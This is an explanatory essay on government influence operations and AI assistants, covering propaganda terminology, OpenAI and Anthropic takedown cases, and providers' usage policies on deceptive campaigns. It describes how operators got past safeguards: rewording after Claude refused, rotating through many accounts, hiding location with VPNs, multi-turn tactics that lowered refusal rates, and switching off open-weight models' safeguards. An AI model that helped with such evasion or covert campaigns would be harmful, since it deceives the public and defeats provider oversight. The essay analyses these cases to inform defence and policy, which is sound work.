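# How AI assistants should respond to influence operations requested by governments

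## What governments ask for and who decides the answer

Governments work hard to change what people think. They broadcast, brief journalists, run embassy accounts, drop leaflets and sometimes create fake personas. Some of the writing now goes to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which draft, translate, plan and write code on request. The companies that make these assistants, their providers, have to decide which government requests their models should carry out.

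Most of the requests are for routine work. In May 2024, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that secret campaigns had used its models to write short comments and longer articles, invent names and biographies for social media accounts, translate and proofread text, and fix simple code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger jobs, in which Iranian propaganda bodies had Claude write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and an organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. An embassy press office would want much of the same help, apart from the invented names. Proofreading is the same job whether the text goes out under a minister's name or a made-up student's, which is a good part of why these requests are hard to judge.

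### The vocabulary

An influence operation, in the broad sense, is an organised effort, open or hidden, to change what an audience believes or does. Military writers tend to use the phrase this way. *Foundations of Effective Influence Operations*, a RAND study for the US Army (Larson, Darilek, Gibran and colleagues, 2009), gives a definition that includes ordinary diplomacy: the coordinated use of diplomatic, informational, military, economic and other national capabilities to foster attitudes, behaviour or decisions among foreign audiences that further US interests.

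Anthropic uses "influence operation" much more narrowly, counting only efforts made with intent "to deceive, distort, or covertly influence", typically by people who hide their part in them. An embassy's signed and honest campaign for a trade deal therefore fits RAND's definition but not Anthropic's. A general who wants help with influence operations may not mean the same work as a company that bans them. It helps to use "influence operation" in the broad sense and "covert influence operation" for one that hides or misstates who is behind it.

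In public diplomacy, a government communicates under its own name with the public of another country. Psychological operations are military messaging meant to influence foreign audiences. The US military renamed them "military information support operations", or MISO, in 2010. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, brought back the old name, PSYOP. His memo, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (Department of War, 2025), describes planned operations to influence "the emotions, motives, objective reasoning, and ultimately the behavior" of foreign governments, groups and individuals.

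That definition covers messages whether or not they are true or signed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations* (2014) requires planners to specify a programme's attribution, along with its themes, audiences and funding. The label therefore covers the leaflets that American soldiers dropped over Helmand, in Afghanistan, in 2006. It also covers a clandestine campaign, begun in 2020, in which the US military used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made Covid-19 vaccines in the Philippines, as DefenseScoop recalled in *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025).

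An older set of terms sorts propaganda by what the audience is told about its source. White propaganda names its true source, grey propaganda names no source, and black propaganda names a false one.

Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, is an example of white propaganda. On its first programme, a fifteen-minute broadcast in German in 1942, the announcer William Harlan Hale told listeners, "The news may be good for us. The news may be bad," and promised them the truth either way. The Broadcasting Board of Governors repeated that pledge in *Voice of America celebrates 75 years* (2017).

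Gustav Siegfried Eins, a radio station run by Britain's wartime Political Warfare Executive, was a pure example of black propaganda. It pretended to be an illegal transmitter inside Nazi Germany. Its speaker, "Der Chef", claimed to be a fiercely patriotic Prussian but was Peter Seckelmann, a refugee from Berlin who made his recordings in England.

Radio Free Europe, which began broadcasting behind the Iron Curtain on 4 July 1950, belongs to the grey kind but comes close to black. Its parent was the National Committee for Free Europe, a group of prominent American businessmen, lawyers and philanthropists who ostensibly raised private money. The committee was in fact a CIA project, and the agency's subsidies ended only in 1971, after a senator revealed them, according to the CIA's own short history, *The National Committee for Free Europe, 1949*. Because the committee hid the CIA's role from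 listeners, it was a false front, meaning an outlet, institute or person that a state invents or secretly controls and presents as independent. The CIA's history links the committee to what people "later called 'public diplomacy'", but that term doesn't fit if it means a government speaking under its own name.

American officials in the 1950s did try to keep white, grey and black propaganda separate. In October 1953 the National Security Council authorised the US Information Agency to distribute unattributed material on matters where the government could admit its role if it had to. It excluded Voice of America from this authorisation, according to the Operations Coordinating Board's *Principles to Assure Coordination of Gray Activities* of 1954.

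The colours describe a message's source, not its accuracy, so even a signed broadcast can be false. The meaning of "propaganda" is also unsettled. The US military long defined it neutrally, then adopted a negative definition in 2010, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *DoD “Clarifies” Doctrine on Psychological Operations*. By 2014 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had deleted the definition.

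### How a state's request reaches an assistant

Some people who work for governments open ordinary accounts and don't mention their employer. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so people working for three Iranian propaganda institutions, one of them under the Ministry of Culture, registered with foreign phone numbers and used VPNs to disguise their location. Anthropic traced them largely because they carelessly named their institutions and roles in conversation and left official branding in the footers of their documents. They might have passed for public relations students if they had been more careful.

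The person using the assistant often works for a company or newsroom that has the state as a client or owner. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one set of accounts to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, using Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles for Russian state media.

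Contractors make it hard to know whether a state is involved. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. Some of the output suggested that the customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned it and found no evidence that any government directed the work. A provider can ban an operation like this for its fake newsrooms without knowing who the client is, but it cannot apply a rule that depends on which government is asking.

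A ministry or an armed force can also buy access openly, under a contract. The provider then knows who the customer is, and the two sides can negotiate what the model may do. The American military is clearly interested in such uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the US special operations university, urges special forces to build AI into their doctrine for psychological operations, including analysis of shifting public sentiment and deepfake "counter-messaging". It is much harder to tell how much of this work already runs on commercial assistants. The public learns about state use mostly from takedown reports, in which providers describe the accounts they banned, and these reports don't cover customers who stay within their contracts.

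### Where the answer is settled

A provider answers a government's request through the model's trained behaviour, the usage policy, account monitoring, and the contract.

Training shapes when a model helps and when it refuses. When a request arrives, the model has little to go on beyond the conversation and any instructions from the developer. It cannot check who the user is or see where the text goes next, but it can decline a particular task. ChatGPT, for instance, refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for the contractor's accounts that OpenAI banned.

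Tests suggest that this works better on a single blunt request than on a persistent user. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports the results of giving two of its earlier models 300 harmful election-related requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. When Anthropic simulated influence operations over many turns, copying the step-by-step tactics of real operators, the rates fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. Operators can also change their approach after a refusal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user who asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants. When Claude refused, the user switched to anonymous sources and carried on.

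The usage policy is the provider's published list of what customers may not do with its models. It gives the company a standard to enforce and a stated reason for closing an account, though it doesn't detect or block anything by itself. It can also cover facts that don't appear in the text a model writes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits hiding the sponsorship of messages meant to sway public opinion. A model can't identify the future sponsor from a request for 200 words on electricity prices, but an investigator who can read the whole account sometimes can.

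Account monitoring provides that wider view. Providers run automated detection and employ investigators who can compare sessions, link accounts and match a model's output to posts online. They often catch an operation while its staff are still choosing targets and drafting material, earlier than a social media company could. They can't directly see what happens to the material after it leaves the platform, so Anthropic relies on outside research to find out. Outsiders also sometimes prompt the investigation. The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

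Besides refusing a request, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. Closing accounts does not shut down the organisation behind them. One man in Bangladesh, whom Anthropic did not tie to any government, had rotated through 29 accounts to keep a fake news operation going, and the company expects the people behind the operation to try again.

A contract can change all of this for one customer by adding prohibitions or by lifting some that bind everyone else. Lifting them for a government is called a government exception. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" where it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The provider's negotiators see the identity, purpose and legal powers that the customer declares. Whether anyone at the company sees the later use depends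 on the access the contract gives them. The provider's greatest power over a government is that it can, in principle, refuse to sign the contract, or end it if the customer breaks the terms.

Governments can also put pressure on providers that refuse their requests. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes. Neither restriction concerned propaganda, but a provider that refuses a military customer's request for propaganda would have to expect similar pressure.

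Most of these controls don't apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model themselves, so the maker can't close accounts or inspect traffic. The only control left is the model's trained behaviour, which a capable operator can train out. OpenAI reports that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines.

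### The disagreement

People fall into three broad camps on how assistants and their makers should respond. The first would forbid covert and deceptive campaigns for every government, friendly or hostile, but allow open communication. The second would help lawful governments persuade foreign audiences, covertly where necessary. Yayboke comes close to this view in *Channeling Augustus*, which urges the United States to use AI agents for influence abroad but never at home. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI and so may have a commercial interest in the question. The third camp would keep assistants out of state persuasion altogether, whether or not the government is named as the source.

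Five questions divide them:

- Can anyone reliably tell public diplomacy from propaganda? A ban on the deceptive kind alone needs a line that a model or an investigator can apply.
- What does the law allow, in peace and in war? Helping "lawful" governments means little until someone says which law, and whose.
- How much does AI add to a state's power to persuade? If it adds little, a refusal costs a government little and protects the public little.
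- Can an assistant recognise these requests, and does refusing them change anything when the user can reword, open another account or download another model?
- Who checks a government that is itself the customer, once the contract has replaced the ordinary rules?

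## What takedown reports show about state use of AI

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). About forty pages of Anthropic's September 2026 report cover such operations. In these cases, states and their contractors mostly used assistants for office work, including progress reports for their superiors. The campaigns that got furthest relied on much older methods, such as forged emails and invented journalists. Russia, China and Iran account for nearly all the 2026 cases, though the companies' methods would tend to find operations from those countries first.

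### How OpenAI rates impact

OpenAI rates most of its cases on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020 and later became principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team. It ranks a campaign by how far its material spreads from the accounts that first posted it:

- **Category 1:** the material stays within one community on one platform.
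- **Category 2:** it reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
- **Category 3:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** mainstream media pick it up.
- **Category 5:** a politician, celebrity or other prominent figure takes it up.
- **Category 6:** it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

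The scale doesn't measure how many people a campaign reaches or whether it persuades them. A post with 150,000 views can be in Category 3 while an article that forty people read on a news site qualifies for Category 4. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it's still an open question whether such campaigns shift public opinion at all.

### Russian campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes "Fish Food", a set of accounts that supplied content to the Rybar network. Rybar is a pro-Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users prompted mostly in Russian, and at least some were probably in Russia. They had ChatGPT write and translate posts that praised Russia and its allies and criticised Ukraine, some of which appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also requested batches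 of short English comments, and OpenAI found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram accounts that declared no link to Rybar.

One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Because all the tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but there is no other obvious explanation for so wide a gap.

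The same user also had ChatGPT work on sales pitches. One listed services Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, including paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify the clients' messages. Another proposed an election interference team, apparently for Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches, so Rybar may never have found a buyer. OpenAI rated the campaign at the top of Category 3.

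A smaller operation in the same report, "No Bell", had more success with news outlets. One account, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write long articles and social media posts about African politics. Many of the articles ran on African news sites under the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norway's research database or Bergen's library, and the author photo matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The name appeared on 53 articles. The user said that one piece, which argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The operation's Facebook pages did badly, and the largest had about 3,000 followers. OpenAI still put the campaign at the low end of Category 4 because real news sites had published the articles.

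The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel, and its website carries research papers and a "sovereignty index" that makes Russia look good. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that users very likely in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the institute. They generated posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told the model to remove any sign in the language that they were Russian. They also used it to write German posts against Ukraine and the EU, and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

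As far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT was not used for the website itself. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. An article on migration policy carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a former German coalition, which came from its parties' colours.

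Journalists and researchers could check much of this themselves. Fortune (2026) reached a woman who did not know the site was using her name, and found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its own current and former experts on the roster, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

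On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which included the first Category 5 campaign it had disrupted. The operation, "Dark Clark", worked from Russia to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and meddled in domestic politics there, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used an invented manager, "Mia Clark", to run a false front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith and did not know that their employer was Russian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

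The high rating stems from an episode in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address in the name of Lima's education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The campaign was rated above earlier ones because a politician had responded publicly, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

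ChatGPT played a modest part in the operation. The operators used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, a few of which circulated widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The highest-rated operation OpenAI has disrupted is a poor example of AI-generated propaganda, because it depended on a fake email address and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

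### Chinese campaigns

The largest effort in the 2026 reports is what Chinese officials call "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned of it from a single user, whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it edited the user's periodic status reports. These described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics for pressuring and silencing critics of the Communist Party. Operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. They had also posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

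Most of the propaganda seems to have been made without OpenAI's models. The user described teams that worked with Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and the posts that OpenAI traced online did not appear to come from its own models. Few people seem to have seen the posts. By the user's count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (about 0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

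OpenAI did not assign this campaign a category, and the Breakout Scale would suit it badly because an operation that frightens one dissident into silence can succeed without any audience. The user claimed, for instance, that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for him brought up impostors.

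The two Chinese clusters that OpenAI banned in June 2026 were much less serious. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", came from the probable government contractor mentioned earlier. Its users posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips arguing that AI data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories about power prices. They also asked for code to automate logins and for help with reports on how to keep fake Facebook accounts active.

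The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technological dominance. The users asked that the cartoons show Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. Related X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked, but OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts. Neither campaign got much genuine engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in Category 1.

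### Iranian campaigns and Anthropic's cases

In "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian half of OpenAI's October report, users invented seven journalists, polished long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and had ChatGPT draft emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI identified almost 100 published or republished articles across roughly a dozen outlets, from July 2025 to October 2026, and rated them Category 4. The same users also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew little response and which OpenAI rated Category 2.

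NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors on Middle East Monitor, a British site. Another persona appeared on Daily Kos, an American site, but only in its community section, where anyone can sign up and post without review. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody has shown how many of them saw the articles.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. OpenAI was more reserved, saying that both October operations resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Both could be right, because fluent English helps a Persian speaker pitching to a British editor much more than it helps someone running a fake think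 tank staffed by locals.

Anthropic's September 2026 report ties some of its influence cases more closely to state bodies, including those involving the three Iranian propaganda institutions and the former Sputnik Moldova editor. The Iranians' use of Claude resembled staff work more than posting. The LKM case is less clear because it shows what an advertising agency can sell but not which state, if any, bought it.

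None of these cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case in the report, about copying a model's abilities, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class. That makes sense if the work is mostly drafting and translation, which cheaper models do well. Anthropic warns that it chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they are a bad guide to typical misuse.

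### The first reports

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None rated above Category 2. All of them mixed AI text with material that people had written or copied. Nimmo said at the time that AI could raise output and improve translation but did not solve the main problem, which was distribution. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said operators would struggle without a credible way to put content in front of people.

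In February 2025, OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) described accounts, probably in China, that wrote long Spanish articles for news sites in Latin America. Some of the articles ran as sponsored content, so the operators may have paid for the space. Nimmo called it the first known case of a Chinese operation placing long translated articles in the region, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

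The rise from Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026 came from campaigns placing stories in real outlets, not from better AI. The models improved greatly over that time, but "Dark Clark" hardly used the model for its stories.

### Fake accounts and planted articles

Sorted by rating, the 2026 cases show a clear split between campaigns that stayed on social media and those that got into the press.

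| Operation | Probable origin | Main route to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | China | Fake social media accounts | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines (comments) | Iran | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Fish Food | Russia | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings | High 3 |
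| Trolling Stone | Several countries | Articles on Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Russia | Articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines (articles) | Iran | Articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Hoax that the Peruvian and Polish press reported | 5 |

OpenAI draws the same lesson from all 30 of its cases: operations that place content in real outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The ratings alone can't prove this, because operations get a 4 on the scale for getting into the media. "Further" here means further from the source. Showing that planted articles reach more people would require comparing readership figures, which the outlets that published "Godsin" have not released.

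Still, the claim is plausible on other grounds. "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" each used both methods, which allows a rough comparison within a single campaign. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its fake news pages on Facebook had a few hundred followers each, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. But regional news sites published some of its articles, which brought them to readers who hadn't looked for them. Appearing in a newspaper also gives an article credibility that it wouldn't get from a new account with no followers.

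"Fish Food" is the main exception. As far as OpenAI could see, Rybar's material never reached the mainstream press, but a single tweet got 150,000 views. Fake accounts do badly mostly because they are new and have few followers, which isn't a problem for a state that has spent years building a large audience or can pay to use one.

### How far to trust the reports

Much of the evidence comes from the operators' own documents. Officials who run propaganda units want to look successful, and they can now use a chatbot to help write their reports. "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns against taking their claims of impact at face value.

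OpenAI looks online for evidence of each claim. When the Chinese user described a website styled as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details, investigators matched the phrase to the logo of a site they had already linked to a Chinese operation in 2024. The user's account of the fake obituaries matched a Voice of America report from 2023. Such matches are good evidence that something happened much as described, but weaker evidence of who did it, since an official can claim someone else's work. Some claims can't be checked this way. For example, the user quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged documents from an American county court, which would leave no public trace.

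The operators' habit of taking false credit also makes it harder to tell who ran "Dark Clark". They claimed stunts that earlier investigators had linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's businesses. One was a made-up story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Leaked documents that Forbidden Stories, a journalism group, published in February 2026 suggest that Russia's foreign intelligence service has since taken over Politology. If the operators' claims were true, they would point towards Russian intelligence, but OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind the operation.

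Each provider also sees only what happens on its own service. The "No Bell" user used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that made videos with other firms' tools. Lautman recounts that in July 2026 the research project All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have seen only part of the same operation.

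The activity a provider does see can be valuable evidence. Nimmo told Axios that OpenAI could not have connected the Chinese tweets and the Latin American articles without seeing that the same users had made both. But a provider won't recognise all the abuse it sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or could serve a malicious purpose. A careful operator who made only such requests might never attract attention.

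Attribution is the weakest part of these reports. OpenAI usually works from the language of the prompts, working hours, VPN use and users' choice of terms, so it hedges its attributions. Its four 2026 reports contain nine covert influence operations. It connected only two of them to an arm of government. It associated the "cyber special operations" user with Chinese law enforcement, and said the data centre contractor was "likely" working for provincial governments. "Trolling Stone" served a private cause. For the other six, OpenAI gave a probable country and sometimes a network or a type of company, but did not establish which institution, if any, was in charge. It thought "Bogus Bylines" looked like a commercial campaign for hire. Headlines that attribute an operation to Iran or Russia therefore often rest on evidence of where the operators were, rather than who paid them.

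### Which governments appear

Of the nine operations OpenAI reported, four came from Russia, three from China and one from Iran. The ninth, "Trolling Stone", had users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places. None of the nine is attributed to the United States or one of its allies. Anthropic's report, which also covers cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons, has cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

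Other reports do include companies in friendly countries. LKM, in Anthropic's report, is French. Stoic, a commercial firm, ran the Israeli operation of May 2024. It used ChatGPT to write articles and comments and to invent people to post them, and some of its activity targeted India's elections. KQED reported that Meta banned Stoic from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a Stoic campaign aimed at American lawmakers, which the ministry denied. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* included "High Five", an operation that OpenAI traced to a marketing company in the Philippines, a US treaty ally. Its accounts posted many short comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

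These cases show that OpenAI and Anthropic will ban firms from friendly countries. In each case, the provider named a company but did not name a government as the company's client, perhaps because it lacked the evidence. Providers often can't identify the client in Russian or Iranian cases either, but the country's name still tends to appear in the headline.

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that Russia, China and Iran run more of these campaigns, and their governments do have a long record of it. But the way campaigns are found and reported would produce a similar list even if they didn't. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so users there break the rules by logging in at all, and the VPNs they use to do it give investigators something to look for, whereas an official in Paris or Manila can open an account normally. Outside tips also affect which campaigns are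 found, and a project like All Eyes on Wagner will send tips about Russians. Governments that buy access under contract and keep to the terms don't appear in the reports at all.

The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI describes its work as stopping attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI, which is not a neutral search for every state that does so. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to expose some of these campaigns. It needs data centres, and its June 2026 report exposed a campaign against them that almost nobody had seen. The campaign may well have been just as OpenAI described it, and OpenAI acknowledged that the wider debate was legitimate. But such a report can make honest critics of data centres look as if Beijing had fooled them, and a company with less at stake might not have given a Category 1 campaign its own report.

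Reporting from outside the companies gives a slightly different list. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) describes operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel that ran on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with little human involvement. In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards. The US officials and security researchers interviewed for the article called the campaigns crude. American officials have their own reasons to talk about Iran and China, so this is not a neutral sample either. But it includes groups in a US partner country as well as two adversaries, and no provider could have detected this kind of operation by monitoring accounts on its own service.

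The takedown record is good evidence that people in Russia, China and Iran use American assistants for covert influence, but very poor evidence that other governments don't. It also can't establish that the companies are biased. To establish bias, outsiders would need to know how many suspicious accounts each company investigated in each country, how many it closed, and how many of those cases it decided not to publish. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's case studies include those figures.

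## Position one: forbid covert and deceptive campaigns for every government

The imbalance in the takedown record would matter less if providers applied the same rule to every government. Under position one, an assistant and its provider should judge a campaign by what it does. They should refuse any state's request for hidden sponsorship, fake people or false claims, and help any state argue its case openly, even if the case is bad.

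Supporters of this position argue that readers can discount or check an article if they know it comes from Russia's foreign ministry, but have no reason to if they think a Norwegian academic wrote it. The same is true if the person who invented the academic works in Washington. Supporters therefore have to accept some refusals that others would regret, such as turning away the writers of Gustav Siegfried Eins during the war against Nazi Germany, or the committee that hid the CIA's part in Radio Free Europe. Refusing to help with the US military's fake accounts about Chinese vaccines is much easier to defend.

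### Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns

The most detailed published version of this view is in the usage policy that Anthropic put into force on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted on 8 October, explains that the company rewrote the policy because state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but the bans sat in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new policy mostly gathers them into one section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which covers commercial as well as political deception, so the same rule now applies to a firm that sells fake hotel reviews and a ministry that creates fake voter accounts.

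Anthropic bans fake personas, accounts, media outlets and organisations, and the impersonation of real ones, when the purpose is to mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely others share a view, or whether they are dealing with a human. The persona "Dr Manuel Godsin" would break this rule because he didn't exist. The Chinese contractor's fake Americans would break it too. They linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices, but they misled readers about who was complaining and how many people were.

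The sponsorship clause applies even when no fake person is involved. It bars customers from misrepresenting or intentionally concealing who sponsors messaging meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers. If an embassy secretly pays a real professor for an article that the professor signs and believes, the embassy breaks the rule by using Claude to draft it, even if every word is true. "Dark Clark" came close to this with the real researchers at its Social Research Center.

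Anthropic also prohibits spreading content through networks of fake or seemingly independent sites and accounts to hide their common source, which fairly describes the French agency LKM's 70 or so news sites. A related clause bans seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. An operator could publish one claim on a dozen sites that look unconnected, and a chatbot that searched the web might then present the claim as supported by several sources. The person who asked might never open any of the sites, so she would be even less likely than an ordinary reader to notice the deception.

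The remaining clauses cover the people who supply such campaigns. Customers may not build, improve or maintain tools for these campaigns, so an engineer who asks for code to create sockpuppets (fake accounts controlled by one person) breaks the policy even without requesting any propaganda. Customers also may not market, sell or seek funding for these services. The sales pitches that a Rybar user wrote with ChatGPT would have violated this clause on Claude, whether or not Rybar found a client.

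A separate section on disinformation covers false claims. It bans creating or spreading "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person", or about events and laws, and it makes no exception for authors who sign their work. The section on elections also bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet, and the use of deception to keep people from voting.

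None of this singles out governments. Anthropic describes its rules as being about how people use its products, and they don't exclude any industry or line of business. A propaganda ministry therefore appears free to use Claude for signed and accurate work, although the policy permits this only by not banning it. In one notable exception, Anthropic does consider who the client is. It forbids identifying content to censor "on behalf of a government organization", although it allows ordinary content moderation.

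An earlier version of Anthropic's policy banned fake personas that misled others about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". An intelligence service with statutory authority for covert action could have argued that it had that legal right. The current policy doesn't contain the phrase.

The November revision also loosened some limits on open persuasion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that Anthropic dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". It also removed automatically generated content for publication from its list of high-risk uses, which had required human review and disclosure of AI use. The company had already moved in this direction in 2025, when it replaced a blanket ban on political advocacy with narrower limits on deception and targeting. The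 policy is now close to a pure rule against deception. A party or ministry that signs its name and tells the truth may now be able to tailor its message to each reader, if it follows the rules on privacy and manipulative techniques.

### How the other companies compare

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter on this subject. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in a single line and don't mention hidden sponsorship. In practice OpenAI enforces a more specific rule. Its August report on the Burke Institute defined covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing the "true identity or intentions" of those responsible. Few governments announce what they hope to gain from a press release, so the definition relies on the word "deceptive" to exclude ordinary diplomacy.

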